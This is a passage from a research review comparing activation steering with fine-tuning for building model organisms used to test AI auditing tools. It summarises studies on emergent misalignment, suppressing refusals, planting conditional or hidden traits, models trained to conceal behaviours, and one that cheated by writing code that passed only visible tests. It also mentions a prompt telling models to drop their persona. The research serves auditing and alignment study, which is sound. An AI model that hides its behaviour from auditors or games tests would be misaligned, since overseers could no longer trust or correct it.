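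A vector and training can produce similar scores without working in the same way. In the follow-up *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It closed more than half of the gap between the original and the fully trained model. The vector mainly made the model begin its answers with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the original model's answers raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Similarly, a vector might make a model choose safe options without reproducing how a trained model weighs a risk.

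In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) report the closest match between steering with constant vectors and training, though in image generators. They fitted the vectors so that each original model's output matched that of a version trained with RL, for example to render text correctly or to make pictures that people prefer. Although the vectors were the same for every prompt and token, they recovered 90.0–96.3% of the improvement in six models. The researchers used many vectors per model (188 in one), which varied with the layer and the stage of image generation.

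Vectors made by averaging the activation changes from training recovered only 12–79%. For text rendering, they recovered 21.5%, compared with 94.4% for the fitted vectors. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that lay along the average, the rest kept 96% of their gain. The largest consistent change in the activations was therefore not the one that improved the text. Copying a trained trait into a testbed by averaging activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its original, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* does, may likewise miss the change that produces the trait.

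Constants did less well when training taught the model something new. For six fictional people whom the original model could not draw, the constants recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply knowledge about public figures.

### The same data, two ways of training

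The main evidence that training instils a trait differently from steering comes from emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used emergent misalignment to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws that the text never mentioned. They asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and counted the answers that a judge model rated both coherent and misaligned. They also trained a control version on secure code written for the same requests.

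Over four runs of the chat model, 3.41% of answers were misaligned after LoRA training and 0.34% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Only LoRA had a clearly higher misalignment rate than its secure-code control, although one of its four runs produced almost no misalignment. The two methods used different learning rates, but the gap remained when the researchers trained LoRA with the same script and learning rate as full fine-tuning (3.50% against 0.12%).

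Drake and Eberstadt also measured which way each model had moved. They defined a misalignment direction as the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. They then compared it with each model's drift, its average activation minus that of the model it came from. Single runs at different ranks gave these results:

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine of drift with the direction, on the texts that defined it | The same, on independent texts |
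|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original texts, LoRA moved the chat model towards misalignment and full fine-tuning moved it away. On independent texts, all four models moved away, and only the ordering stayed the same. Full fine-tuning moved the model away about as far on secure code as on insecure code, so this shift seems to come from the training method rather than the insecure code.

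All the cosines are small. A cosine of 0.17 means that the misalignment direction accounts for only about 3% of the drift's squared length. Drake and Eberstadt also compared the drift with the direction from the base model to the chat model. The drift pointed backwards along that direction, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 (56–64% of the squared length), including after training on secure code. The auditor's task is harder in these trained models than in a steered model, because the part related to the trait is a small fraction of a much larger change, whereas the planted vector is the whole change at a steered model's injection layer.

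The researchers attribute the contrast to capacity. A low-rank addition has little capacity for a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it relies on an existing misalignment direction that happens to help. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the mechanism and can do so without changing the model along that direction. In support of this, they found that pushing the original chat model towards misalignment made it better at predicting the insecure code, but the same push made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

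Factors other than rank also matter. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 LoRA learned nothing, while rank 64 produced 5.1% misaligned answers. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no clear effect of rank. Full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers and LoRA about 25% when the training data were openly harmful medical advice instead of insecure code. When the researchers kept only the strongest directions of the full fine-tuning update, misalignment returned gradually as they kept more. So full fine-tuning can instil a broad trait, but in this case it did so through many directions.

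### Moving the direction to another model

To test whether the misalignment direction alone could cause misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. In one case, they took the direction from a fine-tuned chat model and added it to the raw base model. Across three directions from separate training runs, the recipient models gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of equal length. A fourth run had produced too few misaligned answers to compute a direction.

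A steering vector can reproduce some of what LoRA training did, but the effect depends on which model it is added to. In the original chat model, the direction produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions in 800 attempts. A persona vector for "evil", built from that same chat model with contrasting prompts and added at the same length, produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time.

The persona vector is closer than the misalignment direction to what an experimenter would plant in a testbed, but it seems to differ from what training used. Its cosine similarity with the misalignment direction was 0.35–0.55. In the chat model, the concentration of LoRA's weight changes was 3.7 times the chance level on the misalignment direction and at most about 1.5 times on the persona vector. Some of this gap may come from circularity, since the misalignment direction was itself derived from LoRA-trained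 models.

Removing directions gave a similar result. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 21.0% to 10.1%, but the rate was 27.3% after removing the persona vector. The persona vector was enough to cause misalignment, but there was no evidence that the trained model depended on it. The test was not strong, because the persona vector had its largest effect at the last layer, and removing it from every layer made most of the text incoherent.

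### Steering while the model trains

Drake and Eberstadt also tried to install the trait by adding the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code. When they tested the models with steering off, 0.50% of answers were misaligned, the same as for models trained without steering. The rate was 0.58% for models trained with a random direction. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that a direction can be sufficient to express a trait without being a way to train it into the weights.

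This is weaker evidence of a difference between steering and training than it first appears. Suppose the training data favour a total shift of t along the direction v. If the experimenter already supplies αv, the weights only have to learn

t − αv

and this is all that remains when the steering stops. Steering towards a trait during training should therefore make the weights learn less of it. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, used exactly this method to prevent models from acquiring unwanted traits.

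By the same reasoning, steering away from the trait during training should make the weights learn more of it, and this happened with the bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model, while steering with random directions did not raise them. Training compensated for a vector much as it would if the vector and the trained change added together, which suggests some similarity between them, even though the medical trait involved many directions.

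To keep a planted trait in a testbed, an experimenter has to leave the steering vector in place, for example as a bias. Training with the vector and then removing it may leave the model without the trait, or even with the opposite one.

### One direction with a switch

A trained change can be low-rank and still not behave like a constant. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a preference, such as a love of wolves, writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them picks up the preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that, in Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. When the effect occurred at ranks below 64, the strongest single direction of the learned weight change was enough to produce most of it.

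The preference also depended on the system prompt. The researchers trained one student with Qwen's default prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. With the same prompt, the student at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9% before training, but with an empty prompt it did so in 12.9%. In students that preferred cats or eagles, switching the LoRA addition on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, and switching it off only there removed most of it.

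When Nief and colleagues copied the student's altered MLP outputs into an unaltered model with a different prompt, the preference appeared there too. The word "Qwen" therefore seems to switch on a signal that works in other contexts once it is present. A constant vector could imitate the signal but would leave it on all the time. An auditor who practised on constant vectors would have no reason to try different system prompts, which is how this student's trait is revealed.

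### When a constant vector is a fair model

The evidence supports using a constant vector as a model of narrow, low-rank training that strengthens a concept the model already has. The clearest example is a LoRA that teaches a model to prefer safe options. Even there, a trained vector will probably point in a different direction from one computed with contrasting prompts.

A constant steering vector is a poor model of training that teaches new knowledge, makes a trait depend on context, or spreads the trait over many directions. Full fine-tuning is more likely to spread a trait this way, but the medical and coding results show that the data matter as much as the method. These experiments mostly used small datasets with a single aim, so it is also unclear how well a constant vector would imitate dispositions that a model acquires over a developer's full training process.

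An experimenter can check how well training matches steering for a particular trait. In the invented case, they would fine-tune one copy of the model on safe choices and another on choices that favour neither caution nor boldness. Subtracting the second copy's activations from the first's, on the same tokens, removes much of the drift that any fine-tuning causes. They can then compute R for the remaining shifts. If R is 0.9 in conversations about money but 0.2 in a mixture of other conversations, a constant shift describes the trait well only when the conversation is about money.

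Because the average shift can miss the part that matters for behaviour, the experimenter should also train a constant vector to match the fine-tuned copy's answers. The experimenter should then give the fine-tuned copy and the copy with the vector choices that neither saw in training, including one between a certain $1 and a 50% chance of $1,000. If only the fine-tuned copy takes the gamble, the vector has reproduced that copy's safe choices but not how it weighs risk.

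## Does a steered trait spread and last as a trained one does?

A steered model can match a fine-tuned one on the choices used for fine-tuning and still behave differently elsewhere. Trained traits sometimes appear in conversations unrelated to the training data, can be suppressed by some prompts but not others, and may fade or persist with further training. Researchers have tested steered traits in all these ways but have rarely compared them with trained versions of the same traits.

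### Spread to new situations

Emergent misalignment is a good test of spread, because training on narrow data produces broad bad behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned six models on insecure code with LoRA. It ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 6,000 coding requests and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. It then added these averages to the original model's activations at α = 3 while the model read a new prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer.

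The new prompts came from two benchmarks of harmful requests. A judge model counted the answers that were both coherent and harmful, and another scored the harmful ones from 0 to 100 for code that nobody had asked for. On the benchmark with 313 requests, the results were:

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: steered | Code score: fine-tuned | Code score: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
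| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 44 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 40 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 40 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 33 | 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% | 50 | 8 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model on both benchmarks, with rates on the second of 15–62% for steering and 7–33% for fine-tuning. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also made Qwen3.5-27B more harmful, while vectors from secure fine-tuning had no comparable effect. The lower code scores matter to auditors because stray code in an answer on an unrelated subject is a clue to what a model was trained on, and the steered models mostly lacked this clue.

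These rates do not show that the vectors copied the trained trait, because fine-tuning did not raise the harmful rate on this benchmark in Gemma and Llama, while vectors from the same fine-tuned models raised it to 11% and 20%. A likely reason is that steering shifted the activations more than fine-tuning did. Each vector is the whole difference between the two models at its layer, so adding vectors at several consecutive layers counts that difference several times. In Qwen3.5-27B, the most effective layers were 22 to 25, and four similar vectors at α = 3 would add up to about twelve times the shift that fine-tuning caused.

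The benchmarks also measure something narrower than emergent misalignment. A vector that only weakened refusals would score highly on openly harmful requests, but the paper notes that models with emergent misalignment can still refuse such requests while giving bad answers to innocent questions. Drake and Eberstadt's misalignment direction did not make the original chat model give bad answers to open-ended questions.

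In the test on the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, where coherence fell sharply as steering grew stronger, the harmful rate rose and then fell:

| Strength α | Coherent and harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0% |

About 40 of the 63 answers that were still coherent at α = 3 were harmful, so the fall does not mean that the model became safer.

The online post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* did use open-ended questions. Its author trained four vectors on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, each to make the model continue the same request for web-server code with a different malicious snippet. These vectors often made the model refuse to answer, so the author added another vector to suppress refusals. With both in place, the model gave many more misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions. For example, when asked what it would do as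 ruler of the world, it mentioned surveillance in between 2 and 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector. None of its answers did without steering or with the anti-refusal vector alone.

The four vectors had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.37, far above chance but too low for them to be the same direction. At high steering strengths, the model's answers narrowed from broad misalignment to code and hacking, the subjects of the training snippet. The author speculates that weak steering adds only what fits the conversation, such as general malice, while strong steering replaces the conversation's subject with the vector's own.

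A single example was enough to cause emergent misalignment here, whereas fine-tuning seems to need varied data. In the comments on the post, the author agrees with a reader that fine-tuning can memorise its examples, while a single vector has so little capacity that it tends to learn something general. If that is right, steered traits may spread more readily than trained ones. An auditor who practised on steered models might then expect a few unrelated questions to reveal a trained trait, even when training had confined it to one subject.

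Other vectors have reproduced emergent misalignment only in part. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuning a single layer on insecure code is enough to cause it. Steering the original model with the average change in that layer's activations produces similar misalignment, along with some stray code. But the vector needs a strength of 20 to 150, depending on the layer, and the steered model is less coherent than the fine-tuned one at similar levels of misalignment.

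All these vectors came from training, while experimenters usually build testbeds with vectors from contrasting prompts. Traits steered with vectors from prompts can spread too. Drake and Eberstadt's persona vector for "evil" caused misaligned answers to open-ended questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread for honesty. Its honesty direction came from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake at work and was told either to admit it or to deflect questions about it. Steering along this direction raised scores on a standard honesty benchmark, reduced deception in a game between several models, and doubled the rate at which AuditBench models revealed their hidden behaviours. In these tests, the researchers steered only tokens that fell on the dishonest side of a boundary,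 so a constant bias might not work as well.

### Traits that depend on context

Even a vector that works in many settings may stop working when the prompt describes a personality. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality dimensions as each of 406 fictional characters. They then used linear regression to compute a direction for each dimension from the scores and the model's activations.

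In a test of the direction for extraversion, the model picked the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half typical of extraverts and half of introverts. Steering moved its choices from one kind to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model chose as that character would, and steering had no observable effect at any strength tested. In open-ended answers, steering seemed to change little even without a character description.

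The comparison may have favoured the prompt, because Frising and Balcells steered only the last token of the input, while the model could draw on the prompt's description at every later token. A stored bias acts on every token and might withstand a prompt better. Still, an experimenter who records "extraverted" in an answer key should check whether the model stays extraverted under an ordinary system prompt.

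Experimenters may also want a trait that appears only under some condition, since an auditor's hardest cases include models that behave well except in particular situations. For example, the invented risk-averse model might need to be cautious only about retirement savings. A constant vector is added whatever the topic, so only the later layers could confine the trait to retirement. Wang and colleagues trained their backdoor vector to have a conditional effect, but a vector computed from cautious and bold answers would have such an effect only by chance.

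Conditional steering adds a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute a condition vector c from prompts that do and do not meet the condition, in addition to the usual vector v for the behaviour. While the model reads a prompt, they compare its activation k at a chosen layer with c:

h′ = h + g·αv, with g = 1 if |cos(k, c)| > θ and g = 0 otherwise

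They set the threshold θ by searching for the value that best separates the two kinds of prompt. At some layers the switch works better if it turns on below the threshold instead of above it. In practice they also apply a non-linear function before the comparison. Once the switch is on, steering continues for the rest of the answer.

They used this method to make models refuse harmful requests. A constant refusal vector made the models refuse harmless requests as well, but the switch largely prevented this:

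| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

A switch like this adds to the answer key, because the condition that triggers it needs the same checks as the trait. Suppose the switch in the invented model turns on in 95% of conversations about retirement and in 4% of all others. If one conversation in a hundred is about retirement, the switch turns on correctly in 0.95% of all conversations and wrongly in 3.96%. About four fifths of the cautious conversations would be about something else, so an auditor who reported "cautious in scattered conversations" would describe the model more accurately than a key that lists retirement as the condition.

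The switch can also be gradual. *GAPS* (2026) describes a method called DSAS, which multiplies the steering strength by the output of a trained probe. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found that DSAS did no better than a fixed strength, and proposed to learn the strength directly:

h′ = h + (c·h + b)d

The direction d comes from a probe, as in ordinary steering. Training adjusts only c and b, which determine how much of d each token receives. Ten example answers per task were enough. Across 11 tasks and four models, this method beat steering at a fixed strength in nearly every case. It could make one part of an answer more positive and another more negative, which no constant vector can do.

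This flexibility creates two problems for a testbed. The term (c·h)d is a rank-one addition like those that LoRA learns, so the planted trait is now partly trained. Hsu and colleagues also found that, on several tasks, a learned strength could steer a model even along a random direction. In that case, the information about the behaviour must lie in c and b, and an answer key that defined the trait as d would record only a random direction.

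Conditional plants are also harder to store because a bias term can't hold them. *WAQS* (2026) offers a way to write input-dependent steering into a model's weights, while the earlier weight edits it reviews make the same change for every input. With other conditional steering methods, the experimenter must run extra code and hide it from the testers.

### Contrary instructions

Auditors often tell a model to drop any role it is playing, so a testbed should resist this about as well as a trained model does. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison, giving three small models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and misaligned, by system prompt, by steering and by training. The training used LoRA. Each model first learned to prefer answers that a larger model had written in character, then learned from its own reflections on its character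 and from conversations with itself.

The researchers asked each version 500 questions, each with one of eight added instructions to break character, such as to ignore role-play and answer as its real self. They then used a classifier to identify the persona from the answer. Models with a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Trained personas were the easiest to identify on average.

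Steering resists these instructions better than a system prompt does, which makes sense because an instruction to ignore earlier instructions can cancel a prompt but cannot remove a vector that the experimenter adds at every step. The test may also overstate steering's resistance, because the steered answers were sometimes exaggerated, and an exaggerated persona is easier for a classifier to detect. A judge model rated the trained version's answers more coherent than the steered version's in 78% of comparisons for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma.

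Herbster and colleagues tested steering against more specific instructions, using system prompts that told Llama 3.3 70B to conceal a mistake or dismiss a distressed user. With the best settings, steering raised honesty to between 62 and 77 points out of 100 and compassion to between 71 and 78, and the answers stayed mostly coherent. Frising and Balcells, by contrast, found that a description in the prompt overrode steering completely. The results may differ because Herbster's team computed their vectors from the contrast between honest and dishonest system prompts, or between compassionate and dismissive ones. Each vector is therefore roughly the reverse of the change the hostile prompt makes, so it is well suited to cancelling that prompt. Steering might have more trouble overcoming an instruction unlike those in the contrast set.

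They also ran longer conversations, of five turns about a concealed failure and ten turns with a distressed user. A constant vector made the model repeat itself within answers and across turns. The two methods that steered only some tokens caused much less repetition. In long conversations, a tester might therefore notice the repetition and recognise a copy steered by a constant bias, even if its short answers look normal.

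Models sometimes resist steering without being instructed to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a better explanation while the steering was still on. Llama 3.3 70B recovered in this way in 3.8% of its answers, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials.

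Instructing Llama to return to the topic after straying raised its recovery rate to 14.8%. Much of this recovery is probably a response to the model's own text rather than the result of any awareness of its activations. Unsteered models given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected themselves more often than the steered model did. However, once the steered model had corrected itself, it stayed on topic better than the preceding text alone could explain.

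McKenzie and colleagues chose these vectors to be irrelevant to the question and tuned each one so that first attempts scored only about 30 out of 100. Steering a model to be moderately cautious in answers about money would give it less to correct. But phrases such as "wait, that's not right" could still reveal a steered copy, so the experimenter should search the text for them. The risk may be greater in larger models, although the study cannot separate the effect of size from differences in architecture and training.

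### Further training

Developers often fine-tune a model after somebody has modified it, and a testbed may go through the same process if an auditor wants to know whether later training removes a trait. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusals and another made answers shorter. They then trained all the weights on ordinary data, either by imitation of example answers or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. On average, the models behaved as follows:

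| Behaviour | Original | Steered | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

To measure how much of the steering effect remained, the researchers computed

P = (original − after training) / (original − steered)

which is 1 if the effect survives completely and 0 if the model returns to its original behaviour. For refusals, P averaged 0.31 after imitation and 0.98 after reinforcement learning. The average hides large differences, since P after imitation ranged from −0.04 in one model to 0.56 in another.

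The different results of imitation training and reinforcement learning more likely come from the content of the data than from the training method. Because the datasets and settings also differed, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning disturbs the edit less. About 0.1% of the example answers were refusals, which directly contradicted the edit, while few examples encouraged longer answers. The same imitation training hardly changed the refusal rate of unsteered models, so in steered models it restored a behaviour that steering had suppressed.

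Fine-tuning did this almost without touching the edit. Let E be the change that steering made to the weights and U the change that fine-tuning made afterwards. The share of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. This share was never above 0.79% in any of the 20 training runs, even where refusals had fully returned. Fine-tuning did change the weights along the steering direction more than along random directions, but almost none of that change pointed back towards the original weights. The models must have recovered their refusals by another route, which the researchers did not trace.

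None of these edits added a constant vector. Glass and colleagues removed or strengthened the component the model already had along a direction. They say constant additions cannot be absorbed into the weights, which is true of weight matrices, but a bias can hold a constant vector. Suppressing refusal may also be easier to undo than planting a trait, because the original model already knew how to refuse. The researchers did not compare their models with models trained to behave the same way, so it is unknown whether steered traits wear off faster than trained ones. Trained traits can also wear off. Herbster and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

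The result still matters for an answer key that defines the trait as a vector. Suppose someone fine-tunes the invented model with LoRA on balanced financial advice. The stored αv stays exactly where the experimenter put it, but safe choices might fall from 80% to 45%, close to the original 30%, which gives

P = (30 − 45) / (30 − 80) = 0.3

The key's entry for the vector would still be correct, but its entry for behaviour would be wrong and the label "risk-averse" would be doubtful. The experimenter therefore has to remeasure the behaviour after any further training and record which version of the model each measurement describes.

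A copy in which the vector remains but the behaviour has reverted would also be a useful decoy. A probe along v at the planted layer would probably still classify the model as cautious, and anyone who found the edited bias would probably conclude the same. A method that detects dispositions should rate this copy as only slightly more cautious than the original.

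## Do testbeds made by training have a better answer key?

Training a trait into a model avoids some problems of a constant vector. The trait can depend on context, and the experimenter doesn't have to add anything to the activations. But the answer key is less exact, because the experimenter knows the data and the intended behaviour but not how the model represents the trait. They can find the change in every weight by subtraction. However, that change also includes the effects of the training texts' style and any general drift, and the experimenter can't tell which part carries the trait.

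### What the record leaves out

*AuditBench* contains 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Half of the models learned the behaviour from chats in which the assistant showed it, mixed with ordinary chats. The other half learned from documents about invented tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

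Training on documents and training on chats seem to teach a model different things. Before learning to hide anything, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of answers to probing prompts, and those trained on chats in about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the project. Reading about its behaviour may teach a model a fact about itself, while seeing only demonstrations may teach it a habit, but the answer key has the same entry for both.

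To make the models secretive, the researchers collected confessions and rewrote them to remove the admissions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In a method called KTO, they also learned to avoid the original confessions.

An error in the KTO data shows that even the record of the training can mislead. On average, the target text in 11.2% of the training pairs was a user's message. The affected models learned to finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. The researchers found this only when they searched audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. They corrected the data and retrained the models, which cut the worst model's rate of invented replies from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test.

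The intended behaviour may also be too weak to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller *AuditBench* models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. They decided in advance that a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and that its rate had to exceed the original Qwen's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.

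Only seven models passed. The six that failed included models meant to flatter users, promote themselves or subtly favour Russia's interests. Training may still have changed these models. A subtle bias might appear in fewer than half of all answers, and a model that already flattered users before training would have little room for a 20-point increase. However, an auditor who finds nothing unusual in such a model may be right but would be counted wrong under the answer key.

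### White-box tools help on the easier models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools by giving them to an investigator, a Claude model that questioned each *AuditBench* model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the best tools. These tools used another model to write many varied prompts, such as text for the audited model to continue.

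White-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped only with the models that had learned from documents and hidden their behaviour through SFT:

| Behaviour learned from | Secrecy learned through | Success with chat alone → average with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 40.2% → 46.9% |
| Chats | SFT | Stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Chats | KTO | Fell by 3.8 points |

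The models in the top row were also the easiest to audit overall. Audits of them succeeded 51.3% of the time on average across tools, compared with 22.2% for those in the bottom row. A developer who tested white-box tools only on the easiest models would have concluded that the tools help.

The investigator caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the visible tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in this model, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The researchers call this failure to use a tool's evidence the tool-to-agent gap. An audit can therefore fail even when the activations contain signs of the behaviour.

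### Traces of narrow training

Some trained models are easy to read for a reason largely unrelated to their trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some trained to believe false facts, give harmful advice or keep a word secret.

The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 random passages, most of them unrelated to the training. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer. They read these average differences with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a model and records the words the model predicts. For a model trained to love cats, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the differences back to an organism as steering vectors made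 it write text that resembled its training data.

An investigating agent that had these readings and could ask the models five questions identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can predict the texts better by representing cake all the time. To test this, they removed the constant part of the change. With δ as the average difference and u = δ/‖δ‖, they replaced the organism's activation h by

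h′ = h + (u·(h₀ − h))u

where h₀ is the original model's activation on the same token. This restores the original value along u and leaves everything else alone. On the training documents, the replacement made predictions worse in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, it made predictions better in two of the three, as one would expect if the constant part were overfitting.

Like steered models, these organisms therefore contain a nearly constant shift that subtraction can reveal. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. A diffing method that works on narrowly trained organisms may fail on a broadly trained model.

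Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When there was as much unrelated text as original training data, the agent's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. But in one small Llama model, even a tenth as much unrelated text made the model learn the false facts less well, so an experimenter may weaken the trait while trying to hide its traces.

### One quirk, many recipes

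*The Model Organism Lottery* tests how much the choice of training method matters when behaviour stays the same. Its researchers built 61 organisms from two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military subjects.

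They used seven training methods. Three fine-tuned a finished model on example answers, on documents, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Three more did the same with an equal amount of unrelated data added. The seventh, integrated DPO, put the quirk into less than 2.5% of the data from OLMo's own preference training and then repeated that stage. This is closer to how a developer might instil a quirk by accident.

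The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. The rates were around 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents from their main results because a language model could often guess the OLMo versions' quirk from ordinary answers alone.

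They then read the organisms with four methods:

- activation oracles
- steering with the difference between the organism and its ancestor
- the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into probabilities for words
- the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for the layers still to come

The logit lens gave these results for the OLMo submarine models. The last two columns contain the average probability that the lens assigned to words related to the quirk:

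| Training method | Answers with submarines | Second-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Example answers, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Example answers, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the most readable model scored twenty times as high as the least readable one, although the two behaved similarly. The model that was most readable at the last layer was the least readable one layer earlier. A tester who built only one of these models and read only one layer could have reached very different conclusions about the logit lens, depending on the model and layer.

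The ranking of the training methods also changed between quirks, between reading methods and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The most consistent pattern was that integrated DPO came last or close to last under activation oracles and steering. New training data for the submarine quirk generally made it harder to read, even with the same training method and a similar rate of behaviour. Shuffling the data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to read anyway.

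Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' result, perhaps because they did not hold behaviour constant and mixing can weaken the trait itself.

The researchers also made 96 distilled variants. For each, they trained a clean model of the other family, the student, on an organism's answers to prompts. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the trained organisms but in only 16.3% on their students, and in 5.6% on students of DPO-trained organisms. The researchers suggest that students don't pick up the traces of artificial training texts because they learn from ordinary answers. If so, much of what let the oracles identify quirks in the original organisms came from those texts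 rather than from the quirks themselves.

Some of the distilled variants learned from unaltered models that had the quirk written into their instructions. These prompted teachers were among the easiest models to read, possibly because they also showed the quirk on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts.

All these results come from very small models with harmless quirks. Each quirk appeared at only one strength, so the experiment did not measure how readability changes as a trait gets stronger. Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that a method's score on an organism depends heavily on how the organism was trained.

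### Checking a trained organism

The builder of a trained organism can at least check whether training has damaged it. In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed comparing every organism with its original in three respects:

- **Behaviour:** the organism shows the trait when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
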